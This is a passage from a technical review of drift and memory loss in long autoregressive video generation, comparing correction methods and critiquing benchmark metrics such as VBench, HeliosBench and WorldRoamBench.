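The proposed remedy, FreqForcing, needs no training. It computes attention a second time, using only a few early frames and a freshly processed copy of the preceding chunk, then uses the coarse part of this second result to correct the main one. In 60-second videos, average imaging quality was 66.1 without the correction and 69.4 with it. The gap was wider in 120-second videos, where plain Self Forcing averaged 61.5 and FreqForcing still averaged 69.4.

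An earlier study, FreeLong (2024), found that fine detail decays faster than coarse structure, as Shaulov and colleagues summarise it. This seems to contradict the emphasis on coarse content, but both findings can be true because the videos are generated differently. FreeLong stretches a whole-clip model to make a longer video in one go, so the model never continues from its own finished frames. Detail is lost because the model is generating a length it was not trained on, while the colour shift in Self Forcing develops over a rollout.

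Li and colleagues also didn't establish an order of decay. They plotted coarse content within frames and rapid change between frames, but not fine detail within frames. Imaging quality was only 1.2 points lower when they corrected the fine part of the attention output than when they corrected the coarse part, which is weak evidence that coarse errors matter more.

Chang and colleagues found both kinds of error in one system when they separated the contributions of the individual denoising steps, which settle coarse content first and fine detail last. The early steps shifted colour and exposure, the late steps made the video too sharp, and the middle steps introduced no errors. Excessive sharpness means too much fine detail, whereas FreeLong's videos had too little, so "fine detail decays" can describe opposite faults.

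### Attention sinks and their price

The early frames in an attention sink have had little time to accumulate errors. When Li and colleagues added a sink to Self Forcing without changing its weights, imaging quality in 60-second videos rose from 66.1 to 68.4. The colours still drifted because the model also used damaged recent frames.

Always keeping the early frames can stop a video from moving to a new scene. Yang and colleagues gave the same commands to two versions of a game model, and the one that always kept its first three frames failed to reach the new scene. Their full method, StableWorld, tries to avoid this by matching visual features between frames. While the view stays roughly the same, it keeps the oldest frames and discards later, similar ones. When the view changes, it discards the old frames. On 96 one-minute videos from Matrix-Game 2.0, StableWorld raised imaging quality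 from 63.4 to 73.5 and barely changed the amount of motion.

The evidence that sinks reduce motion is mixed. In a 60-second comparison by Chen and colleagues, two models with sinks, Rolling Forcing and LongLive, had motion scores of 32.1 and 40.9, against 43.8 for Self Forcing, but these models also differ in their training. When Li and colleagues changed only the sink, the motion score rose from 33.0 to 56.9. Plain Self Forcing had nearly frozen in that test, so a sink may restore motion in a model that would otherwise collapse but reduce it in other models.

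*LoL* (2026), from the group behind Self-Forcing++, describes a more conspicuous problem called sink collapse. The video repeatedly snaps back to the sink frame, so a scene suddenly resets or a movement starts over. This is obvious to a viewer, but a score that compares each frame with the first one could improve with every reset.

Ouyang and colleagues also argue that fixed frames make a model less responsive to camera instructions, but their measurements support this only weakly. They tested Deep Forcing, which adds a sink to Self Forcing without retraining. On 32-second driving videos, its camera position error was slightly smaller than Self Forcing's (0.571 against 0.610) and its rotation error slightly larger (15.1 against 14.4). On a second set of driving videos, its position error was larger and its rotation error smaller.

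### How much of the past to use

A sink preserves the beginning of a video but not the frames between the beginning and the most recent ones. FramePack, which Zhang and Agrawala introduced in 2025, keeps the whole history by compressing older frames more strongly. If each frame takes up half as many patches as the next newer one, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … times the size of the newest frame, which never exceeds twice that size. A model can then use a history of any length with nearly constant computation, though the oldest frames keep very little detail.

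This reduces forgetting, but stronger dependence on the past can also spread mistakes, so Zhang and Agrawala combine the compression with their changed orders of generation. An experiment by Po and colleagues in *BAgger* supports this concern. They tested History Guidance, a technique that pushes each new chunk to agree more closely with earlier ones, on the same training data as their other models. Imaging quality fell by 14.6 points over 50 seconds with the technique and by 7.3 without it, and the motion score was also much lower with the technique.

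Removing too much of the past also does harm. Rolling Forcing's overall score rose from 75.1 to 78.4 when TokenTrim deleted 5% of positions, and to 79.7 at 10%. At 20% it fell to 68.3.

The best amount of history may even differ within a single network. Each attention layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Chen and colleagues varied how many recent frames the heads in Self Forcing could use in 30-second videos. With some heads, the video kept improving as the window grew. Others worked best with 10 frames, and a small group with only 5. When they gave each type of head its own selection of past frames, the overall score for 60-second videos rose from 77.9 to 81.2. So part of the conflict between forgetting and drift may come from giving every head the same history.

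### Fixing later frames first

If errors grow because each chunk depends on the one before, generating the video in a different order should limit them. Bendel, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Goodbye Drift* with Anchored Tree Sampling. The method first generates a few frames, called anchors, spread across the whole video. It adds more anchors between them if needed, then fills the remaining gaps, each 33 to 81 frames long. Every gap has a finished frame at both ends, so an error inside one gap can't spread into the next. At 16 frames per second, a model working from start to finish needs at least 356 successive 81-frame chunks to make a 30-minute video, while with Anchored Tree Sampling every frame is only a few steps from the first anchors.

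Bendel and colleagues tested two trained models, LongLive and Reward Forcing, on five 30-minute videos. They ran each model in sequence and also used it to fill the gaps in the tree. The sequential runs cleared their cache about every 192 seconds, so they measured how much imaging quality changed between two clearings. The change was 5.9 points in sequence and 1.5 in the tree for LongLive, and 3.2 and 1.4 for Reward Forcing. The sudden jumps when the cache was cleared also shrank, from 6.5 to 1.4 points for LongLive.

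Since the model drifted much less with the same weights in a different order, the sequential chain must cause a good part of the drift. The comparison isn't perfect, because the anchors came from the original whole-clip model, which may make better frames. Both quality scores also rate single frames, and no score measured motion, so a still video could do well. That risk is smaller here than for videos made from text alone, because the task was to redraw existing footage from a fixed camera, and the poses, edges or depths in that footage determined much of the movement.

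The tree didn't solve forgetting, because nothing fixes an object's appearance within a gap if the object is absent from both ends. Hands that left the picture could look slightly different when they returned. A bad anchor also spoils everything generated from it. In a one-minute drone flight, the method failed because the first anchors copied the style of the opening frame too closely.

*DCARL* applies a similar idea to moving cameras. One network generates widely spaced keyframes together, and another fills in the video between them. On the 32-second driving videos, the Fréchet Video Distance rose from 191 in the first eight seconds to 314 in the last eight, a much smaller increase than for the sequential models. This metric compares both motion and appearance with real footage, so freezing the video would not have improved the score. Removing the keyframes increased the camera position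 error from 0.237 to 0.387.

Keyframes can also make video too still, because the second network can copy them. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this problem by adding noise to the keyframes. On 16-second videos, the distance from real footage was 247 with clean keyframes, 241 with noise in training only, and 202 with noise in both training and generation. Noise during generation helped here but not in Po and colleagues' test, probably because this network had trained with the same fixed amount of noise.

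Both methods need information about the whole video before they start. Anchored Tree Sampling needs the source footage or a track of poses or depths, and *DCARL* needs the full camera path. A live game can't provide this information because the player hasn't given the later commands yet. The system could guess those commands and generate a later frame, but would have to discard it as soon as the player turned in another direction. Bendel and colleagues leave fully interactive video to future work that combines their tree with sequential generation.

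### Looking ahead during training

Prospective Forcing, from October 2026, brings some information about the future into ordinary sequential generation. During training, two small extra networks predict the model's internal features for the next two chunks. Once the model reaches those chunks, the training program compares the predictions with the actual features and adjusts both the extra networks and the main model. This encourages the main model to keep information that will matter later. After training, the model can generate video without knowing the user's future commands.

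Shen and colleagues compared Prospective Forcing with six other methods on the same 30-second task. These included Causal Forcing++, which supplied the starting weights for Prospective Forcing, and Video-Mirai, which, like Prospective Forcing, trains a model's internal features to anticipate the future. All seven methods use the same base model, and Shen and colleagues retrained all the other methods except Video-Mirai.

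| Method | Drift (lower is better) | Overall quality score |
|---|---|---|
| LongLive | 3.43 | 80.8 |
| Prospective Forcing | 3.64 | 82.7 |
| Rolling Forcing | 5.32 | 80.1 |
| Causal Forcing++ | 5.52 | 79.1 |
| Self Forcing | 6.18 | 78.8 |
| CausVid | 9.02 | 77.0 |
| Video-Mirai | 11.90 | 75.1 |

A more controlled comparison holds the starting weights and self-rollout training fixed. Adding the predictions reduced drift from 5.32 to 3.28. The model was trained on its own histories in both cases, so a lack of such training can't explain the difference. Shen and colleagues attribute drift to the fact that training a model to produce the next chunk doesn't require it to keep what it will need later. This is plausible, but their mathematical analysis doesn't connect it to drift, and Video-Mirai's result shows that anticipating the future isn't enough by itself.

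LongLive has the lowest drift in the table, but its motion score is only 62, compared with 100 for Prospective Forcing. In one example, a rally car stays in almost the same position relative to the camera for 30 seconds. Shen and colleagues found an even clearer case of low drift with little motion in two variants of their own method, in which each extra network predicted several future chunks at once instead of one.

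| Variant | Drift | Subject consistency | Imaging quality | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 5.32 | 84.4 | 68.2 | 98.5 |
| One chunk per network | 3.28 | 87.0 | 66.0 | 100.0 |
| Three chunks per network | 2.58 | 94.2 | 71.4 | 17.0 |
| Five chunks per network | 2.05 | 95.3 | 70.9 | 23.5 |

A developer who compared only the drift, consistency and imaging scores would pick one of the last two variants, which score best on all three but produce videos that hardly move.

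Consistency scores can also hide a real improvement. When Yang and colleagues applied StableWorld to Oasis, the motion score rose from 12.7 to 29.9 and imaging quality from 67.7 to 74.7, but subject consistency fell slightly, from 98.9 to 98.6. The original model had scored well on consistency because its collapsed scenes barely changed. Li and colleagues likewise attribute plain Self Forcing's high scores for smooth motion and background consistency to nearly static, unusable videos.

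## Automatic scores for visual and identity drift

Researchers usually compare long-video models using VBench, a set of automatic tests that Ziqi Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, when most models made clips of only a few seconds. It gives separate scores for qualities such as sharpness, motion and consistency. A full run takes 6,230 videos made from 946 prompts, according to *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026). VBench tests short clips thoroughly, but several of its scores can stay high while a longer video deteriorates.

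### How a good score can hide drift

Two of the VBench scores rate single frames. The imaging quality score comes from MUSIQ, a network trained on people's ratings of photographs to detect blur, noise and compression damage. The aesthetic score comes from another network, trained on ratings of how attractive pictures are. Each video gets the average over its frames, so shuffling the frames wouldn't change either score.

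Averages can also make a stable model and a drifting one look alike. In the 30-second comparison by Shen and colleagues, the average MUSIQ score was 68.8 for Self Forcing and 69.1 for LongLive, although Self Forcing drifted nearly twice as much.

Subject consistency does compare frames with each other. VBench uses an image-recognition network called DINO to turn each frame into a list of numbers, or feature vector, and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The cosine similarity is 1 if the directions are identical. For a video of T frames with vectors d₁ to d_T, the score is the average, over every frame t after the first, of

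½ × [cos(d₁, dₜ) + cos(dₜ₋₁, dₜ)]

Half of the score compares each frame with the first one, and half with the frame just before. The second half is almost useless for detecting slow change. Suppose a man's face changes steadily over a minute of video at 16 frames per second, until the similarity between the last frame and the first is only 0.50. If the feature vector turns at a constant rate, the similarity between neighbouring frames stays above 0.999999. The similarity to the first frame averages 0.83, because the early frames still closely resemble it, so the final score is 0.91.

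If an evaluator cuts the same minute into 12 five-second clips and scores each one, the average is 0.999. A sudden change late in the video also lowers the score only slightly. If the face stays the same for 54 seconds and its similarity then drops to 0.50 for the last six, the score for the whole video is 0.97.

Small changes may not affect the score at all. Inbasekar and colleagues point out that VBench's feature networks shrink each frame to 224 × 224 pixels, which averages away subtle changes in a subject. These models commonly output frames of 832 × 480, which have about eight times as many pixels.

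Another criticism, from Cui and colleagues, who developed Self-Forcing++, is that VBench gives over-exposed frames high scores. Results from other groups partly support this. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, CausVid's 30-second videos included an over-exposed close-up, yet its average MUSIQ score was only 2.7 points below the best. The aesthetic score seems even less sensitive. In *MovieRoll*, Ge, Kong and colleagues (2026) rated 60-second videos from 1 to 10. CausVid got 8 for aesthetics and 1 for naturalness, which a vision-language model judged, while their own model got 7 and 10. These tests don't isolate exposure from CausVid's other faults, but they show that a video can look badly wrong and still get a high aesthetic score.

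### Drift that counts as motion

Researchers usually check for frozen videos with VBench's motion score, Dynamic Degree. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. A video counts as moving if its strongest flow exceeds a threshold, and the score is the percentage of videos that count as moving. One of Shen and colleagues' variants, for example, scored 17.0 because 34 of its 200 videos met the threshold.

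The Dynamic Degree threshold can catch a frozen video, but any movement can pass it, including the sliding of a background that should stay still. *Steady-Forcing* (2026), a method for long nature videos with a fixed camera, reports the best background consistency and imaging quality of the methods it compares, but the lowest or second-lowest Dynamic Degree at every length. Keeping a riverbank still reduces the total optical flow, even if the river keeps moving.

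*SNF-Bench* (2026), a test for fixed-camera videos, measures movement separately in the regions that should move and those that should not. Across seven model versions, Dynamic Degree correlated at 0.93 with movement in the regions that should have stayed still. Causal Forcing, a relative of Self Forcing, had the highest Dynamic Degree of the seven and the worst score for background movement. The regions that should have stayed still in its videos moved almost as much as those that should have moved. The correlation is based on only seven averages, but the ranking fits the explanation in *Steady-Forcing*.

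VBench-Long, a version of the benchmark for long videos, has the same weakness. In a comparison in *Wave Forcing* (2026), Causal Forcing had the highest VBench-Long quality score, 82.2, and the highest Dynamic Degree, 96.6. In separate measurements, it scored 71.1 out of 100 for preserving the subject and 11.1 for camera drift, where lower is better. *Wave Forcing* calls this level of stability unusable. Rolling Forcing was more stable, scoring 92.8 for the subject and 0.17 for camera drift, but its Dynamic Degree was only 36.6.

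A high motion score with a low drift score rules out freezing, but the motion may come from a sliding camera. To check, someone has to watch the videos or measure the background separately.

### Formulas for change over time

There are several ways to measure how a frame score such as MUSIQ changes during a video. Po and colleagues' drift score is the average frame score over the first fifth of the video minus the average over the whole video.

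HeliosBench, a long-video benchmark from *Helios* (2026), compares the two ends of the video. If q is the chosen score, Ge and colleagues give the drift as

|q(first 15%) − q(last 15%)|

*Reward Forcing* (2025) cuts a one-minute video into 30 clips of two seconds and uses the standard deviation of their imaging quality. With sⱼ for the score of clip j and s̄ for the average of all 30, this is

√[((s₁ − s̄)² + … + (s₃₀ − s̄)²) / 29]

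The third formula comes from WorldRoamBench, a benchmark for interactive world models by Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*. It averages the frame score over every three-second window, with a new window starting each second, and compares the best window with the worst:

D = (best − worst) / best

Xu and colleagues chose this formula because they often saw models collapse in the middle of a video and partly recover. For example, a 60-second video might have an imaging quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.70 for the first 24 seconds, 0.40 for the next 12 and 0.68 for the last 24. The table compares it with a video whose quality falls linearly from 0.70 to 0.40, one that freezes on a sharp first frame, and one that is poor throughout.

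| Video | Average quality | First 15% against last 15% | First fifth minus average | Standard deviation | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses and recovers | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Declines steadily | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Frozen | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor throughout | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the start and end of a video almost completely misses the 12-second collapse. D detects the collapse but is nearly the same for the steady decline, so it doesn't show whether the damage lasted. D would also be unchanged if the declining video were played backwards and so improved. The standard deviation ranks the two damaged videos in the opposite order from the start-to-end comparison.

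None of the formulas in the table can distinguish between the frozen video, the poor one and a perfect one. Average quality is enough to identify the poor video, but identifying the frozen one also requires a motion score. *Clean Forcing* (2026) reports a real case in which drift alone was misleading. After 30 seconds, a base model's measured drift shrank while its MUSIQ score kept falling, so the paper recommends reading the two together.

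A five-second window can average away a collapse of one or two seconds, so Xu and colleagues use three-second windows. They overlap the windows because a collapse could otherwise be split between two of them. In the most extreme case they found, the same video had a D of 0.47 with separate windows and 0.67 with overlapping ones. Very brief faults still have little effect on D. If quality drops from 0.70 to 0.40 for half a second, D is only 0.07.

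Drift figures from different papers are seldom comparable, even for the same model and the same frame score. Shen and colleagues measured a MUSIQ drift of 6.2 for Self Forcing, while the figures in *Clean Forcing* range from −0.3 to 1.1. The negative value means that *Clean Forcing* keeps the sign of the drift, which can matter because videos that improve then cancel out videos that get worse in the average. HeliosBench takes the absolute value for each video before averaging.

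### HeliosBench at 10, 30 and 60 seconds

HeliosBench converts nine measurements into ratings from 1 to 10 and adds them up with fixed weights, for a maximum total of 9.96. Naturalness and agreement with the prompt count for about a quarter each. Drift in aesthetics, smoothness, agreement with the prompt, and naturalness is rated separately, and each of these four ratings counts for about a tenth. Aesthetics, smoothness and motion over the whole video count for 3% each.

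Ge and colleagues used 200 prompts to compare their MovieRoll models with ten others. The table gives the totals for six of the models.

| Model | 10 s | 30 s | 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieRoll-Distilled | 7.52 | 7.26 | 7.03 |
| Helios-Base | 7.14 | 6.75 | 6.39 |
| LongLive | 6.76 | 6.45 | 6.09 |
| CausVid | 4.58 | 4.88 | 4.69 |
| Helios-Distilled | 7.04 | 5.16 | 4.13 |
| Self Forcing | 5.63 | 3.78 | 2.88 |

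Helios-Distilled scored higher than LongLive at 10 seconds but almost two points lower at 60 seconds. Self Forcing led CausVid by a point at 10 seconds and trailed it by nearly two at 60, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that Self Forcing's advantage disappears in longer videos. The top ranking calls for more caution because Ge and colleagues were testing their own model and rewrote all the prompts with a tool they had designed for streaming video.

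CausVid looks stable partly because of how drift is scored. Its naturalness was rated 1, the lowest rating, at all three lengths. But its rating for naturalness drift, where a higher number means less drift, rose from 2 at 10 seconds to 6 at 30 and 8 at 60. The first 15% of the video lasts 1.5 seconds at the shortest length and 9 seconds at the longest. The longer opening probably already contains most of the damage, so the ending can't look much worse.

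Smoothness drift, one of the four drift ratings, does not affect the comparison between models. Every model got a 10 for it at every length, so it adds the same 0.99 points to every total.

Under these weights, a frozen video could also get the highest total. It would get 10 for all four drift ratings and for smoothness, and would lose only 0.27 points for having no motion. If it got 8 for aesthetics and 5 for both naturalness and agreement with the prompt, its total would be 7.08, slightly above the best 60-second result in the table. A judge might well give a frozen video less than 5 for naturalness, but then the judge's rating, not the motion score, would be what keeps it from ranking first.

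The motion score is also flawed. According to Ge and colleagues, the program averages the direction of flow over all pixels and frame pairs before taking the absolute value. The motion of two people walking past each other in opposite directions can therefore cancel out, while a slow slide of the whole picture counts in full.

### WorldRoamBench

WorldRoamBench tests generated video that a user steers. Each of its 1,006 cases pairs a starting image with a 10- to 60-second sequence of key presses. Four keys move the viewer or character and four turn the view. Some cases use a first-person view, and others show a character from behind. Since the models accept different kinds of input, Xu and colleagues translate the key presses into camera paths or written instructions where necessary.

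They tested 12 models, ten of them open. The other two, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster, are closed products that a program operated through their websites. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, so they were testing one of their own company's products.

The overall score is the average of four parts, each out of 100: following commands, visual quality, physics, and memory of places and characters. The visual part averages four numbers: aesthetic quality, imaging quality, and 1 − D for each of the two. In Xu and colleagues' first-person tests, the 12 models averaged 63.2 on short videos (up to 15 seconds), 59.8 on middle ones (up to 30 seconds) and 54.0 on long ones (up to 60 seconds).

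Every model's overall score fell as videos got longer, but by very different amounts. Genie 3 lost 7.5% of its score between short and long videos, while Tencent's HY-World 1.5 lost 25.0%. The top four models, including HY-World 1.5, were within about two points of each other on short videos, but HY-World 1.5 was 14 points behind Genie 3 on long ones. A test using only videos of up to 15 seconds would have missed most of the gap between these two models that a user would see after a minute.

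Most of the drop in the overall average comes from memory, which accounts for about 6.0 of the 9.2 points lost. Visual quality accounts for 2.4 and command following for 0.7. Physics contributes nothing because Xu and colleagues measure it only on 60-second videos and use the same score at every length. If physical errors also become more common as a video runs, the overall average doesn't reflect that.

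The next table gives the visual results in first-person view. The last two columns show D as a percentage, averaged over videos of all lengths.

| Model | Visual score, short | Visual score, long | Imaging drift | Aesthetic drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-WM-AR | 77.4 | 71.3 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| SANA-WM | 74.4 | 66.5 | 17.5 | 21.8 |
| LingBot-World | 73.0 | 65.0 | 22.5 | 21.2 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 73.8 | 64.6 | 19.4 | 22.6 |
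| Genie 3 | 68.0 | 64.5 | 25.9 | 17.2 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 72.4 | 64.1 | 22.4 | 24.9 |
| Yume 1.5 | 74.5 | 63.7 | 22.4 | 23.9 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 72.8 | 63.4 | 20.2 | 26.3 |
| Happy Oyster | 69.2 | 63.4 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 67.3 | 54.3 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| minWM | 66.8 | 48.9 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

The choice of frame score can reverse a conclusion about how much a model drifts. Genie 3 had the least aesthetic drift of all the models but the second-most imaging drift. Its visual score started in tenth place, near the bottom, and moved up to fifth on long videos because most other models' scores declined faster.

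Models also got worse at different times. In 60-second videos, minWM's average aesthetic score fell from 0.64 to 0.31, mostly within the first 40 seconds. Scores for Happy Oyster and SANA-WM dipped at around five seconds and then partly recovered, so a five-second clip would end at about their lowest point.

As with HeliosBench, a frozen video would do well on the visual score alone. A video that repeats a single frame with an aesthetic score of 0.60 and an imaging score of 0.69, SANA-WM-AR's averages, would get 82, more than any model in the table. WorldRoamBench penalizes a frozen video elsewhere in its scoring, because the view doesn't follow the user's commands.

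### How much of the decline is real?

D is the gap between the best and worst moments of a video. It tends to grow with length, even if quality goes up and down without any trend, because a longer video has more moments to choose from. Xu and colleagues warn that researchers should compare D only between videos of similar length. But D makes up half of the visual score, which they compare across lengths and include in the overall score.

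A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. A 15-second video contains five three-second windows, and a 60-second one contains 20. If the quality of each window varied independently and normally around a constant level, the expected gap between best and worst would be 2.3 standard deviations for the short video and 3.7 for the long one. When Xu and colleagues tested their settings, D averaged 0.14 in 15-second videos. If this were all random variation, D would rise to about 0.22 at 60 seconds even with no decline in quality, and the visual score would fall by about four points. The actual fall, averaged over the 12 models, was 9.6 points, from 71.9 to 62.2.

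On these assumptions, less than half of the fall comes from the formula. The formula's share could be larger if the quality score varies slowly, for example when the camera turns from a detailed street to an empty sky for ten seconds. MUSIQ may score the sky lower even though the video has not degraded.

Plots of average quality against time avoid this problem because they don't depend on selecting the best and worst moments. They show that some models do decline. For example, minWM's average aesthetic score falls from 0.64 to 0.31, which can't be a result of the choice of windows.

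For SANA-WM-AR, the same plots show no decline in imaging quality, which averaged 0.691 in the first three seconds of the 60-second videos and 0.692 in the last three. Yet its average imaging D was 16.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute such differences to dips that a start-to-end comparison misses, which probably explains some of them. But the start-to-end change and D aren't directly comparable. The start and end scores are averages over 117 videos, so improvement in some can hide decline in others, while D counts any change within a single video, including harmless changes of scenery. Measuring D on real footage from a moving camera would show how high it can be without any generation error.

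### Has the person changed?

None of the frame scores can detect identity drift. If one man gradually becomes another, every frame may still be sharp and attractive. Measuring agreement with the prompt won't help much either, since two different women in red coats fit "a woman in a red coat" equally well.

The simplest test for drift is to measure each frame's similarity to the first, and this works better without the neighbouring-frame half of VBench's formula. In the example of the slowly changing face, the last frame's similarity of 0.50 clearly indicates drift, while the combined score of 0.91 does not. But similarity to the first frame also drops when nothing has gone wrong, such as when a person turns away from the camera or the user walks round a street corner.

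WorldRoamBench tries to score the character separately from everything else. In the third-person videos, a tracking program called SAM 2 outlines the character in every 20th frame, which gives 72 pictures for a one-minute video at 24 frames per second. Xu and colleagues remove the background and give the cut-outs, in order, to a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-PLUS. The model compares the whole series with the first picture and gives a score from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to ignore changes in viewpoint and lighting and to lower the score for changes in identity, body structure or clothing. Because it receives early and late pictures together, it can detect a change too slow to show between neighbouring frames. In one example with a middling score, the character's body kept its proportions, but a tie appeared partway through.

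The program scores a video only if it can track the character. Xu and colleagues draw a box around the character in each sampled frame and compare it with the previous box. In at least 90% of comparisons, the area the two boxes share must be at least 40% of the total area they cover. This excludes videos in which the character disappears for a long time or jumps across the screen. It could also exclude videos with legitimate movement, since a box that shifts sideways by half its width fails the comparison.

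Only five of the models could generate third-person videos. The table gives their identity scores, rescaled to 0–100. The last column is the score multiplied by the share of videos that passed the tracking test, which is the same as giving every excluded video a zero.

| Model | Videos that passed | Identity score | Score with exclusions as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Oyster | 96% | 81.1 | 78 |
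| Genie 3 | 84% | 78.0 | 65 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 54% | 73.9 | 40 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 40% | 67.5 | 27 |
| LingBot-World | 36% | 62.2 | 22 |

LingBot-World's identity score covers only the videos in which the model kept the character on screen and in a plausible position, about a third of the total. The score therefore leaves out most cases in which the character vanishes, a worse failure than a change in clothing. Counting excluded videos as zero widens the gap between the first and last models from 19 points to 56. This correction is rough because the pass rates cover all third-person cases, not just those used for identity, and some excluded videos may have been harmless. Xu and colleagues make a similar adjustment by multiplying each model's overall third-person score by its pass rate.

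These results don't establish how fast identity drifts, because Xu and colleagues compared short, middle and long videos only in the first-person view, where there is no character to follow.

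## Tests that leave a place and return to it

Revisit consistency is how well a place matches its first appearance when the camera returns to it. Researchers test it by having a model generate video in which the camera leaves a place and comes back. For example, a script might hold the left-turn key and then the right-turn key for ten seconds each. If the model carries out both turns exactly, the last frame should match the first.

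Models often don't follow the requested camera path exactly, which can lead to two opposite mistakes. Suppose the camera turns 90 degrees to the left but only 75 degrees back. The last frame shows a view 15 degrees away from the original, and comparing it directly with the first frame counts that difference as forgetting. If the camera hardly turns at all, a sofa in the first frame never leaves the picture. The last frame then matches the first almost perfectly, and the model seems to have an excellent memory.

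### Finding the right frame to compare

*MIND* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten mirrored paths in which the camera moves or turns and then retraces its route. It pairs each frame on the way out with the frame that should show the same view on the way back, and averages the squared differences between their pixels. The error is zero for a perfect return, but also for a video in which nothing moves. Each action lasts only 24 frames, or one second, so the earlier views may still be in the model's context window when the camera returns.

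*WBench* (Ying, Hu et al., 2026) chooses the return frame by position instead of timing. The program MegaSaM estimates the camera's position and direction throughout the video. *WBench* then takes the return frame whose estimated view is closest to the starting view and compares it with the first frame using DreamSim, a measure of perceptual similarity. This corrects for a camera that returns too early or too late, but it can't help much if the camera never gets back, as in the 75-degree turn example. A second version of the score also samples frames from the middle of the trip, which can help identify a camera that never left.

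Xu and colleagues object that *WBench* compares only the opening view, so a model could restore that view and replace everything else it had shown. They also tried matching frames by estimated position along the whole route. In their examples, the scene was visibly preserved, but the structural similarity of the matched frames (SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures) was at most 0.554. They say the scores were low because models often cover different distances on the way out and back, some add camera movements that nobody requested, and the position estimates contain errors. They selected these examples to justify a different method, but a small shift in viewpoint does change many pixels.

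Another option is to leave out doubtful cases. *WorldMark* (2026) skips a case if the model didn't follow the command or if its speeds on the way out and back differ too much. It also requires at least two seconds between paired frames, to avoid comparing near-identical ones. But each model is then scored on a different set of videos, and a model with poor control may be judged mainly on its easiest ones.

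### Comparing shapes instead of frames

For WorldRoamBench, Xu and colleagues compare the 3D shape of everything visible before and after the camera turns back:

1. A program estimates which movement the model actually carried out in each frame, and splits the video where the outward movement changes into the return.
2. It estimates the depth of each part of the picture and converts each half of the video into a point cloud, a set of points in space that lie on the visible surfaces. It discards sky, water and reflections, whose depth is hard to estimate.
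3. It shifts and rotates the second cloud to fit the first, but rejects the new alignment if the fit is poor or clearly worse than before.
4. It measures how far the points in each cloud lie from their nearest neighbours in the other.

Some distance remains even if the place hasn't changed, because two scans of a wall don't land on exactly the same points. The method therefore needs a standard for how close two scans can be. Let O be the cloud from the first visit and R the cloud from the return. To get σ(O), the program takes two random, non-overlapping samples of O and averages the distance from each point in one to the nearest point in the other. It obtains σ(R) in the same way. δ(O→R) is the average distance from a point in O to the nearest point in R, and δ(R→O) is the reverse. The two ratios are

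retention = min(1, σ(O) / δ(O→R))

anti-hallucination = min(1, σ(R) / δ(R→O))

Retention falls when something from the first visit is missing, and anti-hallucination falls when something new has appeared. The memory score is the harmonic mean of the two ratios, 2ab/(a + b), so it is low if either ratio is low.

Suppose σ is 2 centimetres for both clouds, and a statue has vanished from a square by the time the camera returns. The average distance from the old points to the new ones is 5 centimetres, so retention is 0.4. Everything visible on the return was there before, so anti-hallucination is 1. The memory score is 0.57, while an ordinary average would be 0.70.

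This method tolerates a camera that returns to a slightly different spot, but it ignores colour and texture, so a wall that changes from red to blue could get a perfect score. A camera that barely moves should also score well because it scans the same surfaces twice, and the first-person memory score doesn't correct for this. Quality drift can lower the score too. If the picture has broken down into blocks of colour, the estimated shapes won't match, even if the model still had access to the original view.

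### Memory over a minute

In the first-person tests, the average memory score of the 12 models fell from 65.4 in short videos (up to 15 seconds) to 54.5 in middle ones (up to 30) and 41.3 in long ones (up to 60). The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| SANA-WM | 70.8 | 46.5 | 61.0 |
| SANA-WM-AR | 71.0 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
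| Lyra 2.0 | 73.7 | 69.5 | 53.9 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 77.2 | 67.6 | 38.1 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 73.0 | 59.8 | 29.9 |
| LingBot-World | 57.8 | 44.0 | 26.3 |

Genie 3 and HY-World 1.5 scored three points apart on short videos but almost 24 apart on long ones. Across all 12 models, a model's score on short videos barely predicted how much its score fell on long ones, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

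Memory scores can fall in longer videos because the model retains less of the scene or because the camera goes further off course. HY-World 1.5's score for following commands fell from 93.7 to 77.4 between short and long videos, so some of its apparent memory loss may come from poor control. Poor control doesn't explain the result for Matrix-Game 3.0, which had the largest proportional drop in memory score (59%) while its command score fell only from 92.3 to 89.9.

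The individual figures are also uncertain, because the test has only 103 first-person memory cases across all three lengths, and each figure in the table averages a few dozen videos. SANA-WM's drop and recovery could be partly chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the average decline of 24 points.

### Comparing a return with the rest of the same video

*R2M-Bench* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of the nearly still camera. It combines 100 starting images with three camera routes. The first goes out and comes straight back, the second adds a change of direction, and the third is a loop that returns to the start without retracing its path. The videos have about 481 frames, or 30 seconds at 16 frames per second.

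From each video, the program collects three kinds of frame pairs:

- **Revisit pairs** are frames for which the commands put the camera in nearly the same place, facing nearly the same way. They are at least a fifth of the video apart.
- **Gap-matched pairs** are about as far apart in time as the revisit pairs but don't involve a return. They show how similar two distant frames of this video usually are.
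- **Short-range pairs** are a few frames apart, usually less than a second. They show how similar frames are when the model has had almost no time to forget.

Let R, B and S be the average similarities of the revisit, gap-matched and short-range pairs. Then

MemoryGain = R − B

Normalized Memory Ratio = (R − B) / (S − B)

The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A ratio of 0 means that frames from the first visit and the return are no more alike than any two frames equally far apart. A ratio of 1 means that they are as alike as frames a moment apart.

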